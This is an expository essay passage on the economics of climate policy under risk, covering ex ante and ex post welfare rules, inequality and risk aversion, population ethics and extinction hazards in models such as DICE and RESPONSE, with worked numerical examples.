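In 2009 the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophe could dominate the calculation. With η at 2, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone who consumes $400 a year as to someone who consumes $40,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people now on $40,000 will have descendants on $400, that chance alone makes a future dollar worth $10 today. If the disaster would leave them $40 a year, the figure is $1,000. The right policy then depends on how poor the survivors would be, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

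Weitzman combined this point with a statistical analysis of "fat tails", distributions in which extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. Fleurbaey and colleagues think the result comes mainly from the enormous value of a dollar to the destitute. They add that the disaster need not impoverish everyone. If the same one-in-1,000 disaster would push one person in 100 down to $40 a year, a policy that gives everyone a future dollar is still worth $10 a head today because of that small group.

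These numbers are a reason to doubt the utility function. When η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so starvation counts as infinitely bad. People do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they will cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. A floor on utility would give catastrophe a large but finite weight. Catastrophic risk also does not always favour more action. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that attempts to limit warming through geoengineering could themselves fail disastrously.

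### Before or after the coin lands

To separate caution from concern for equality, one has to give up part of Harsanyi's theorem. The ex ante approach values each person's risky prospect first and then combines people. The ex post approach combines people within each possible outcome first and then averages over outcomes. In the version that Zuber and his co-authors discuss, social welfare is

W = Σᵢ E[uᵢ(EDE)]

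where EDE is the equally distributed equivalent, which varies with the outcome, E is the average over outcomes, and uᵢ is person i's utility function. Inequality aversion goes into the EDE and risk aversion into uᵢ, so the two can differ. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, had earlier singled out this class of rules, without Zuber, as the only one that avoids serious drawbacks of the alternatives.

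Suppose two people must choose between two policies. Under policy A, a coin toss decides who gets 9 units of consumption and who gets 1. Policy B gives each of them 3.5 for certain. Each person's utility is the square root of consumption. Society is more averse to inequality than the two people are to risk, and its equally distributed equivalent is the geometric mean of the two amounts (the square root of their product).

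| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Certainty equivalent for each person | 4 | 3.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent in every outcome | 3 | 3.5 |
| Ex post welfare, W | 3.46 | 3.74 |

Under A, each person's expected utility is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2, the same utility as a sure 4 gives. Both people therefore prefer A to B, and so does an ex ante planner. Yet however the coin lands, the result is worth only 3 to society, less than the 3.5 from B. The ex ante planner has chosen a policy that the same planner will judge worse in every outcome. This violates dominance, the principle that an option that is better in every outcome is also better before the outcome is known. An ex post planner avoids the contradiction by choosing B, against the wishes of both people.

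Harsanyi's utilitarian avoids both problems. The sum of the square roots is 4 under A and 3.74 under B, so A is better both before and after the toss. But the utilitarian avoids the problems only by ranking (9, 1) above (3.5, 3.5), and someone more averse to inequality would reject that ranking.

Zuber and his co-authors lean towards the ex post approach because they regard violations of dominance as irrational. There is a good case for overriding the two people's choice of A here. They know in advance that one of them will end up with 1 and then wish they had chosen B, and they agree on A only because neither knows who the loser will be.

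The ex post approach is also less averse to risk than the example suggests. Suppose policy C gives both people 9 or both people 1, depending on a coin toss. Each of them values C at 4, the same as A, so the full Pareto principle requires society to rank A and C equally. Under the ex post formula, C is worth 4 and A only 3, because C never leaves one person worse off than the other. C therefore ranks above B, as both people prefer.

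A policy that gives 9 to one named person and 1 to the other is a harder case for the ex post approach. Its ex post value is 3, the same as A's, although most people would think A's coin toss fairer. Fleurbaey and Zuber admit that their approach ignores this kind of fairness, and they leave largely open how to combine it with rationality.

### The axioms and where they lead

*Fair management of social risk* (2017) derives the ex post formula from axioms. When there is no risk, society's ranking of policies must agree with its ranking of riskless outcomes. The ranking of risky policies must take the form of an expected value, which guarantees dominance. It must also follow unanimous preferences when everyone shares the same fate, as in policy C, a condition Fleurbaey and Zuber call "Pareto for equal risk". With some technical assumptions, these axioms imply that society should maximise a weighted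 sum of people's expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but with the equally distributed equivalent in place of each person's own consumption. The axioms do not fix the weights or the degree of inequality aversion.

Fleurbaey and Zuber show by example that dominance alone would not be enough. In a version of their example with numbers added, two people always receive equal amounts, but one judges a prospect by its worst outcome and the other by its average. Policy F gives each of them 1, 3 or 32 with equal probability, and policy G gives each 0, 20 or 33. The cautious person values F at 1 and G at 0, while the other values them at 12 and about 17.7. If society adds the square roots of these values, it prefers F by 4.46 to 4.20.

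Suppose a forecast rules out the third outcome. The cautious person still values F at 1 and G at 0, but the other person now values F at 2 and G at 10, so G wins by 3.16 to 2.41. If the forecast instead confirms the third outcome, G wins by 33 to 32. Society would choose F while knowing that either forecast would make it switch to G. That would be a serious fault in climate policy, which governments revise as they learn more. Requiring society to maximise an expected value rules out this kind of reversal.

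Fleurbaey and Zuber also tried a stronger Pareto condition, under which society must follow unanimous preferences between a shared risk and an unequal but certain distribution. They added that attitudes to risk should not affect the ranking when there is no risk, and that more equal distributions are at least as good. Only an extreme rule satisfies these conditions. Under this rule, the equally distributed equivalent is the lowest consumption in each outcome, and society evaluates it with the utility function of the most risk-averse person. Policy A is then worth 1, so giving each person 1.01 for certain would be better, even though total consumption would fall from 10 to 2.02.

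Fleurbaey and Zuber say that anyone who finds unlimited inequality aversion ethically problematic can accept either a weaker rationality requirement or the weaker Pareto condition. The weaker Pareto condition seems the smaller sacrifice, because it still respects people's attitudes to risk when they face a common danger.

### The dead and the possible

If a person's date of birth should not affect how much they count, the equally distributed equivalent has to cover everyone who ever lives. The consumption of long-dead ancestors can then change what society should do now. Suppose a living person with square-root utility can consume 4 for certain or take an equal chance of 16 or 1, and society's inequality aversion is 2. If this person had one ancestor, who consumed 1, the ex post formula ranks the certain 4 higher. If the ancestor consumed 100, it ranks the gamble higher, even though the living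 person's options and preferences are the same.

*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), also by Fleurbaey and Zuber, shows that the only ex post rules that avoid this problem are the utilitarian sum and a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion only if individual utilities stay within certain limits. The geometric mean in the coin-toss example avoids the problem because an ancestor's consumption multiplies the value of every option by the same factor. Fleurbaey and colleagues conjecture that the problem is manageable even for other rules, and that including the dead amounts to adjusting the probabilities of good and bad outcomes.

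Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so two possible versions of the 23rd century may have no inhabitants in common. Each person would then exist in only one version and would never face the risk of living in one rather than the other. Society therefore cannot use these future people's attitudes to risk to decide how cautious to be.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2025, take this up directly. They allow for risk about what people will receive, whether they will exist and what they will want, and prove that no ranking can meet even minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for preferences ex ante. They describe three ways out:

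- Drop the ex ante Pareto principle and use an ex post rule.
- Give up expected value at the social level and combine people's certainty equivalents ex ante.
- Let the utility functions that describe people's attitudes to risk also determine how well off they are compared with one another, even when there is no risk.

Accepting the last of these restores much of the link between caution and equality that Zuber and his co-authors set out to break. In the earlier paper, the ex post rule used the risk attitudes of the people concerned. Here the utility function applied to the equally distributed equivalent is "arbitrary", so the analyst must make an ethical choice about how cautious society should be, as well as about η.

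### What caution does to climate policy

Separating the two attitudes does not automatically raise the SCC. Fleurbaey and colleagues report that their co-author Maddalena Ferranna examined the discount rate under ex ante and ex post rules in her 2015 doctoral thesis. She found that it could rise or fall, depending on the kind of risk and on whether risk aversion or inequality aversion was stronger.

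Fleurbaey and Zuber reach a similar result for a tax today that makes a future catastrophe slightly less likely. The following figures assume two generations of equal size, risk aversion of 1, inequality aversion of 2 and a small probability of disaster. If people consume $40,000 today and their descendants will too unless a disaster cuts them to $10,000, the ex post formula justifies a tax about a third higher than the utilitarian one. If people consume $10,000 today and their descendants will have $40,000 unless a disaster keeps them at $10,000, it justifies less than half the utilitarian tax. The extra concern for equality gives more weight to whichever generation is worse off, and in the second case the people paying the tax are already as poor as the disaster's victims would be.

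Zuber has also studied the timing of a collapse. The standard formula adds up utility over the years, so if consumption is constant and there is no time discounting, a certain collapse in 100 years is as good as an equal chance of collapse now or in 200 years. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks*, compared this additive formula with a multiplicative one that has no time discounting, but under which the certain date is better. Both formulas can account for the same economy if pollution creates no risk of collapse, but when pollution makes collapse more likely, reducing that risk is worth much more under the multiplicative formula.

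The numbers come from the working-paper version of *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014). Its additive formula uses Nordhaus's time discount rate of 1.5%. In the model, a collapse reduces people's consumption to 85% below its initial level.

| Yearly collapse risk added by tripling pre-industrial carbon | Additive formula | Multiplicative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Almost no change from business as usual | Carbon stays below twice its pre-industrial level |
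| 1% | No cleaner technology in the first years, and a modest response later | About 40% of output goes to cutting emissions immediately |

Switching from the additive formula to the multiplicative one had about the same effect on policy as multiplying the risk by 100.

That factor depends heavily on time discounting. When consumption and the collapse risk are constant and both formulas give the same discount rate, the value of reducing risk is higher under the multiplicative formula by a factor of 1 + (time discount rate / yearly risk). If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the factor is 16 with a time discount rate of 1.5%, but only 2 with Stern's 0.1%. In the simulations with Stern's rate, the two formulas led to very similar policies, mainly because the lower rate made policy under the additive formula much stricter. Zuber and his co-authors on the SCC already reject ordinary time discounting,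 so the result adds little to their case for strict policy. It is a better reply to Nordhaus, because even someone who insists on matching market interest rates could support deep cuts in emissions.

The multiplicative formula also conflicts with ex post equality. It implies catastrophe avoidance, a preference for a known number of deaths over a gamble with the same expected number. In the coin-toss example, this caution favours policy A, which always leaves one person with 1, over policy C, which may leave two. The ex post formula ranks C above A. Bommier and Zuber argued in 2008 that catastrophe avoidance is the natural assumption, while Fleurbaey has defended the opposite view because he dislikes the inequality between victims and survivors. Zuber has co-written work on both sides, although Bommier and colleagues do not say which formula is right.

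### When nobody knows the odds

All these rules need probabilities, but the evidence on many climate risks is too thin to supply them. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner argued in 2014 that analysts should admit this, and they recommend ambiguity aversion, which means giving more weight to the less favourable of the plausible probabilities. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of a plan to cut emissions that has a 40–90% chance of success and a plan to adapt to warming that has a 50–80% chance. An ambiguity-averse planner rates these chances at close to 40% and 50%, and so prefers adaptation, even if both are unlikely to be that low at once.

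Ambiguity aversion can violate dominance too. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 30% and 70%. A bet that pays 10 if it happens is worth 3 on the most pessimistic view, and so is a bet that pays 10 if it does not. A planner who values bets this way would rather have a sure 4 than either bet. But if the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between the bets, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the probability of the event, so the gamble is worth 5. The planner then prefers the coin toss to the sure 4, despite preferring the sure 4 to either bet the toss could lead to.

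Disagreement about probabilities also makes unanimous preferences less persuasive. Two people may support the same sea wall because one expects severe flooding and the other expects little flooding but many construction jobs, and at least one of them is wrong. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), society can respect unanimous preferences both ex ante and ex post when the probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty. If people focus on the worst plausible probabilities, Fleurbaey and Zuber's stronger axioms require society to adopt the most pessimistic beliefs anyone holds. They doubt this is rational, and suggest that society should settle on one set of probabilities before combining people's preferences.

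## Population: whether the number of future people counts

Climate change may affect how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether a larger population is better in itself. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, so enough extra people with good lives can make up for a lower average. It implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In 2014 Zuber and the economist Geir Asheim proposed rank-discounted utilitarianism to avoid this conclusion. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by well-being per person, so adding millions of people with excellent lives makes an outcome worse if it lowers the average even slightly. Surveys find support for both total and average utilitarianism.

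### When a forecast fixes the population

In the simplest case, the choice between the two views makes no difference to the SCC. Suppose N people will ever live, regardless of climate policy, and there is no time discounting. Average welfare is then total welfare divided by N. An extra ton lowers the total by M and the average by M/N, while taking a dollar from people today lowers the total by m and the average by m/N. As Fleurbaey and colleagues point out, N cancels in the ratio of the two losses, so the SCC is M/m on both views.

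Averaging over everyone who ever lives, however, has the odd consequence that whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how well people lived in the Stone Age. Averaging within each period and then adding up the averages avoids this, but the N no longer cancels, because each period has its own population.

Suppose there are 5 billion people today and 10 billion in a later period, all equally rich, and climate damage will cost each of the later people $1. With no time discounting, a total utilitarian would have people today pay up to $10 billion to prevent it. Under the period-by-period formula, the damage lowers the later average by $1, which is as bad as lowering today's average by $1, so people today should pay at most $5 billion. A later person's dollar counts half as much as a dollar today because the later population is twice as large.

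In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (2017), Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, including Fleurbaey and Spears but not Zuber, measured how much this matters. They ran the 2013 version of DICE with Nordhaus's settings (a time discount rate of 1.5% and inequality aversion, η, of 1.45). They compared the United Nations' high and low population projections, which differ by one child per woman. Switching from the low projection to the high one raised the SCC in 2025 by 85% under the total formula and by 5% under the period-by-period average.

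In the total formula, population growth offsets time discounting. If the population grows by 1% a year, a time discount rate of 1.5% reduces the weight on average well-being by only about 0.5% a year. Scovronick and colleagues found that moving from the low population projection to the high one changed the best policy about as much as cutting the time discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1%. That cut accounts for most of the difference between Nordhaus and Stern.

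This is good evidence that population belongs in the debate, but the 85% is the effect of changing the population forecast rather than the ethical view, which determines how much the forecast matters. Much of the uncertainty concerns sub-Saharan Africa. When Scovronick and colleagues gave only that region its low projection in a regional version of the model, the optimal carbon price for 2025 fell by about 11%, far more than when they did the same for any other region.

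A larger population also lowered the peak temperature under the best policy, because the higher carbon price ended emissions sooner. An earlier study found the opposite, but it used a 1994 version of DICE that mistakenly assumed the cost of cutting a given share of emissions would rise over time.

The two formulas differ more sharply on whether governments should try to slow population growth. In the model, if climate policy follows the total formula, limiting warming to 2°C would cost about $43 billion less in 2025 under the low population projection than under the medium one. That saving is well above the estimated $5 billion a year needed to give all women in developing countries access to modern contraception. Yet under the same formula, the low projection is worth only 40% as much as the medium one, because far fewer people ever live. Under the average formula, it is worth 0.6% more.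 Leading climate-economy models use the total formula, so they do not support the common advice to slow population growth for the sake of the climate, unless smaller populations have large benefits that the models leave out.

The 40% depends on the consumption level at which the model treats an extra life as neither good nor bad, which is $3,775 a year in DICE. This level has no effect on the SCC if the population follows a fixed forecast, but it becomes important if policy can change the population.

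Slower population growth would do little for the climate. In *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, Budolfson and Spears (2021) modeled an immediate worldwide shift to birth and death rates that would eventually hold the population steady. The population would still exceed 9 billion in 2060 because so many of today's girls have yet to reach childbearing age. With no other climate policy, peak warming in their model fell only from 7.1°C to 6.4°C.

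### When emissions change how many people live

If warming reduces the number of people who ever live, the SCC rises on the total view. On the average view it rises only if average well-being falls too. Zuber has studied this case with Fleurbaey and two French economists, Aurélie Méjean and Antonin Pottier. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, use a number-dampened utilitarian function, a form that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1989:

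U = N^β × average of [u(c) − u(c̄)], where u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η) for any η other than 1

Here N is the number of people who ever live and c̄ is a consumption threshold. The population weight β ranges from 0 (the average view) to 1 (the total view). At β = 1, adding a person who consumes c̄ leaves welfare unchanged.

Even a small β can rank a larger population above a richer one. Let η be 2 and the threshold be 1, so that a person's utility above the threshold is 1 − 1/c. Compare 10 billion people who each consume 10 units with 40 billion who each consume 9. Average utility is 0.900 in the smaller population, 1.25% higher than the 0.889 in the larger one. The larger population is four times the size, so it ranks higher if 4^β exceeds 1.0125, which happens once β is above about 0.009. At β = 0.1, it would rank higher even if its members consumed only 4.7 units each.

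A β of 0.1 looks close to the average view but often gives the same ranking as the total view. Utility can never exceed 1 in this example, and someone who consumes 10 units already has 0.9. Average utility therefore differs little between well-off populations, so their size decides which is better.

### Extinction as a discount rate and as a cost

Nobody knows how many people will ever live, so Méjean and colleagues average welfare over the possible dates of extinction. They have no time discounting of the ordinary kind. The weight on the well-being of people in generation t is

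θₜ = sum, over every T from t onwards, of P_T × N_T^(β−1)

where P_T is the probability that generation T is the last, and N_T is the number of people who will have lived by then. At β = 1, this weight is simply the probability that generation t exists, which is Stern's reason for discounting.

At lower values of β, later generations count for less. Suppose there will be one generation or two, of equal size and a century apart, with a 10% chance of extinction before the second. On the total view, the second generation gets 90% of the first one's weight, a discount of about 0.1% a year. On the average view, each person's well-being is divided by the number of people who ever live. The first generation has a 10% chance of being the only one, in which case its members count double, but the second generation's well-being is always divided by the size of both. The second generation therefore gets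 82% of the first one's weight, a discount of about 0.2% a year. So the total and average views give different SCCs when extinction is possible, even if emissions don't contribute to it.

If emissions do make extinction more likely, the SCC gains a new term. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber had earlier defined the social value of reducing catastrophic risk, written ξ, as the amount of consumption worth giving up per unit of reduction in the hazard rate. With this value, the formula that Méjean and colleagues give for a small change in policy implies that

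SCC = present value of [lost consumption + ξ × increase in the hazard rate]

In the two-generation example, both generations consume 10 units a head, η is 2, the threshold is 1 and there is a small risk of extinction between the generations. On the total view, the first generation should give up about 0.9% of its consumption to cut that risk by one in a thousand. At β = 0.1 it should give up about 0.12%, and on the average view nothing, because a second generation that lives as well as the first does not raise the average. On the average view, survival has value only if later people will be better off, and many people would reject the view for that reason alone.

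### How small a risk is enough

Méjean and colleagues tested the function in a climate-economy model called RESPONSE and published a revised version of their study in 2020 as *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*. In the working paper, they compared business-as-usual emissions with two paths that limit warming to 3°C and 2°C. They set the hazard rate at 0.1% a year, as in Stern's review, plus between one in 10 million and one in 100 a year for each degree of warming above 1°C. At one in 100, humanity would have a 33% chance of surviving a century at 2°C, compared with 90% under the baseline hazard alone.

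They had to run the model for 10,000 years, by which time the chance of survival is close to zero. A shorter run leaves out much of the benefit of delaying extinction and can make business as usual look best when it is not.

With ordinary climate damage included, the choice at moderate values of η was between 2°C and 3°C:

| Added yearly hazard per °C | Lowest β tested that favours 2°C, with η at 1.5 | Lowest β tested that favours 2°C, with η at 2.5 |
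|---|---|---|
| None | No value (3°C is always better) | No value (3°C is always better) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Population ethics therefore matters most when the added hazard is small but not zero. The choice of β does not change the recommended target when there is no added hazard, or when the hazard is one in 10,000 or more. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears have argued that climate policy may depend little on population ethics. These results support their argument at both ends of the range, but at a hazard of one in a million the average view and the total view lead to different targets.

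Inequality aversion (η) has a less predictable effect. In most models, a higher η leads to weaker climate policy because future people are richer. This also happened on the average view with an added hazard of one in a million. The best path there was 2°C when η was 1 or below, then 3°C, then business as usual when η was 3 or above. At β = 0.1, the best path went from 2°C to 3°C and back to 2°C as η rose. On the total view, 2°C was best at every value of η.

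The two-generation example helps to explain the return to 2°C. On the total view, raising η from 2 to 3 increases what the first generation should give up from 0.9% of its consumption to about 5%. A higher η lowers the value of a little extra consumption for well-off people much more than it lowers the value of their existence. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) describe the same two effects in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*. A higher η gives less weight to ordinary damage in a richer future and more weight to the catastrophe.

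A 2019 draft of that study, *When opposites attract*, compares 250 carbon budgets, which are limits on total emissions from 2015 to 2250. They range from 400 billion tons of carbon dioxide, consistent with 1.5°C of warming, to 5,800 billion, which would bring more than 6°C. In the draft's results, with η at 2.5 and β at 0.5, an added hazard of one in 10 million per degree cuts the best budget from 4,600 billion tons to 2,800 billion. With the same hazard and η at 3, moving from the average view to the total view cuts the best budget from 5,000 billion tons to less than 1,600 billion, which would keep warming close to 2°C.

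In the draft, both very low and very high inequality aversion favour tight budgets, unless β is close to zero. The four economists see room for a political compromise, since people who disagree about inequality could support the same climate target. That seems optimistic, because people with moderate views on inequality would want a looser target.

At an added hazard between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the tightest budget is best for every combination of η and β in the draft. At one in 10, the best budget becomes looser again, because future generations are then so unlikely to exist that it is better for people today to consume more.

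### How far to trust these results

Both studies rank policies without computing an SCC, so they show the direction of the extinction term's effect but not its size in dollars per ton.

Researchers cannot determine the size of the added hazard from data because humanity has never gone extinct, and Méjean and colleagues call their values illustrative. They chose the lowest value, one in 10 million, to be a few orders of magnitude below the baseline. Over a century at 10°C of warming, it would reduce the chance of survival from 90.479% to 90.471%. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm or rule out so small an effect. Yet it lowers the best budget by 1,800 billion tons, much as small chances of disaster dominated Weitzman's calculation.

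The baseline hazard matters at least as much. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If warming stays at 3°C and adds one in 10 million to the annual hazard for each degree above 1°C, that expected future shortens by about ten weeks. With a baseline of 0.01%, humanity can expect 10,000 years, and the same added hazard shortens that by 20 years, a loss 100 times as large. Stern's 0.1% hardly affects an ordinary SCC, but it has a large effect here.

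The consumption threshold has a similar effect. If it were 5 instead of 1 in the two-generation example, the first generation should give up only 0.1% of its consumption with η at 2, and 0.15% with η at 3. The value of survival would still rise with inequality aversion, but far less steeply.

In the 2017 working paper and the 2019 draft, extinction is also all or nothing. The hazard depends only on temperature, so a richer or better-prepared society is no safer, and in the draft the whole species disappears within a decade. The 2023 article instead describes a sharp fall in population and consumption per person, which is easier to believe. The models also treat everyone in a generation as equally rich and use one η for both risk and inequality, two simplifications that Zuber criticises in his other work. The results are a good reason to include extinction in the SCC, but they depend too much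 on unknown numbers to support a particular carbon budget.

Warming can also reduce the population gradually. Pottier, Fleurbaey, Méjean and Zuber studied deaths from the health effects of climate change in a 2021 article in *Ecological Economics*. Economists usually count such deaths as lost years of life and value each year at a proportion of consumption. This method includes the harm to those who die but leaves out the children they would have had. On the total view, the loss of those children's lives adds to the social cost of carbon if the lives would have been good, while on the average view it matters only if it changes the average.

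All these formulas count only humans, which is one reason Fleurbaey and colleagues think existing SCC estimates are probably too low. They don't correct for this because there is no agreed way to compare the well-being of creatures with very different needs and nervous systems.
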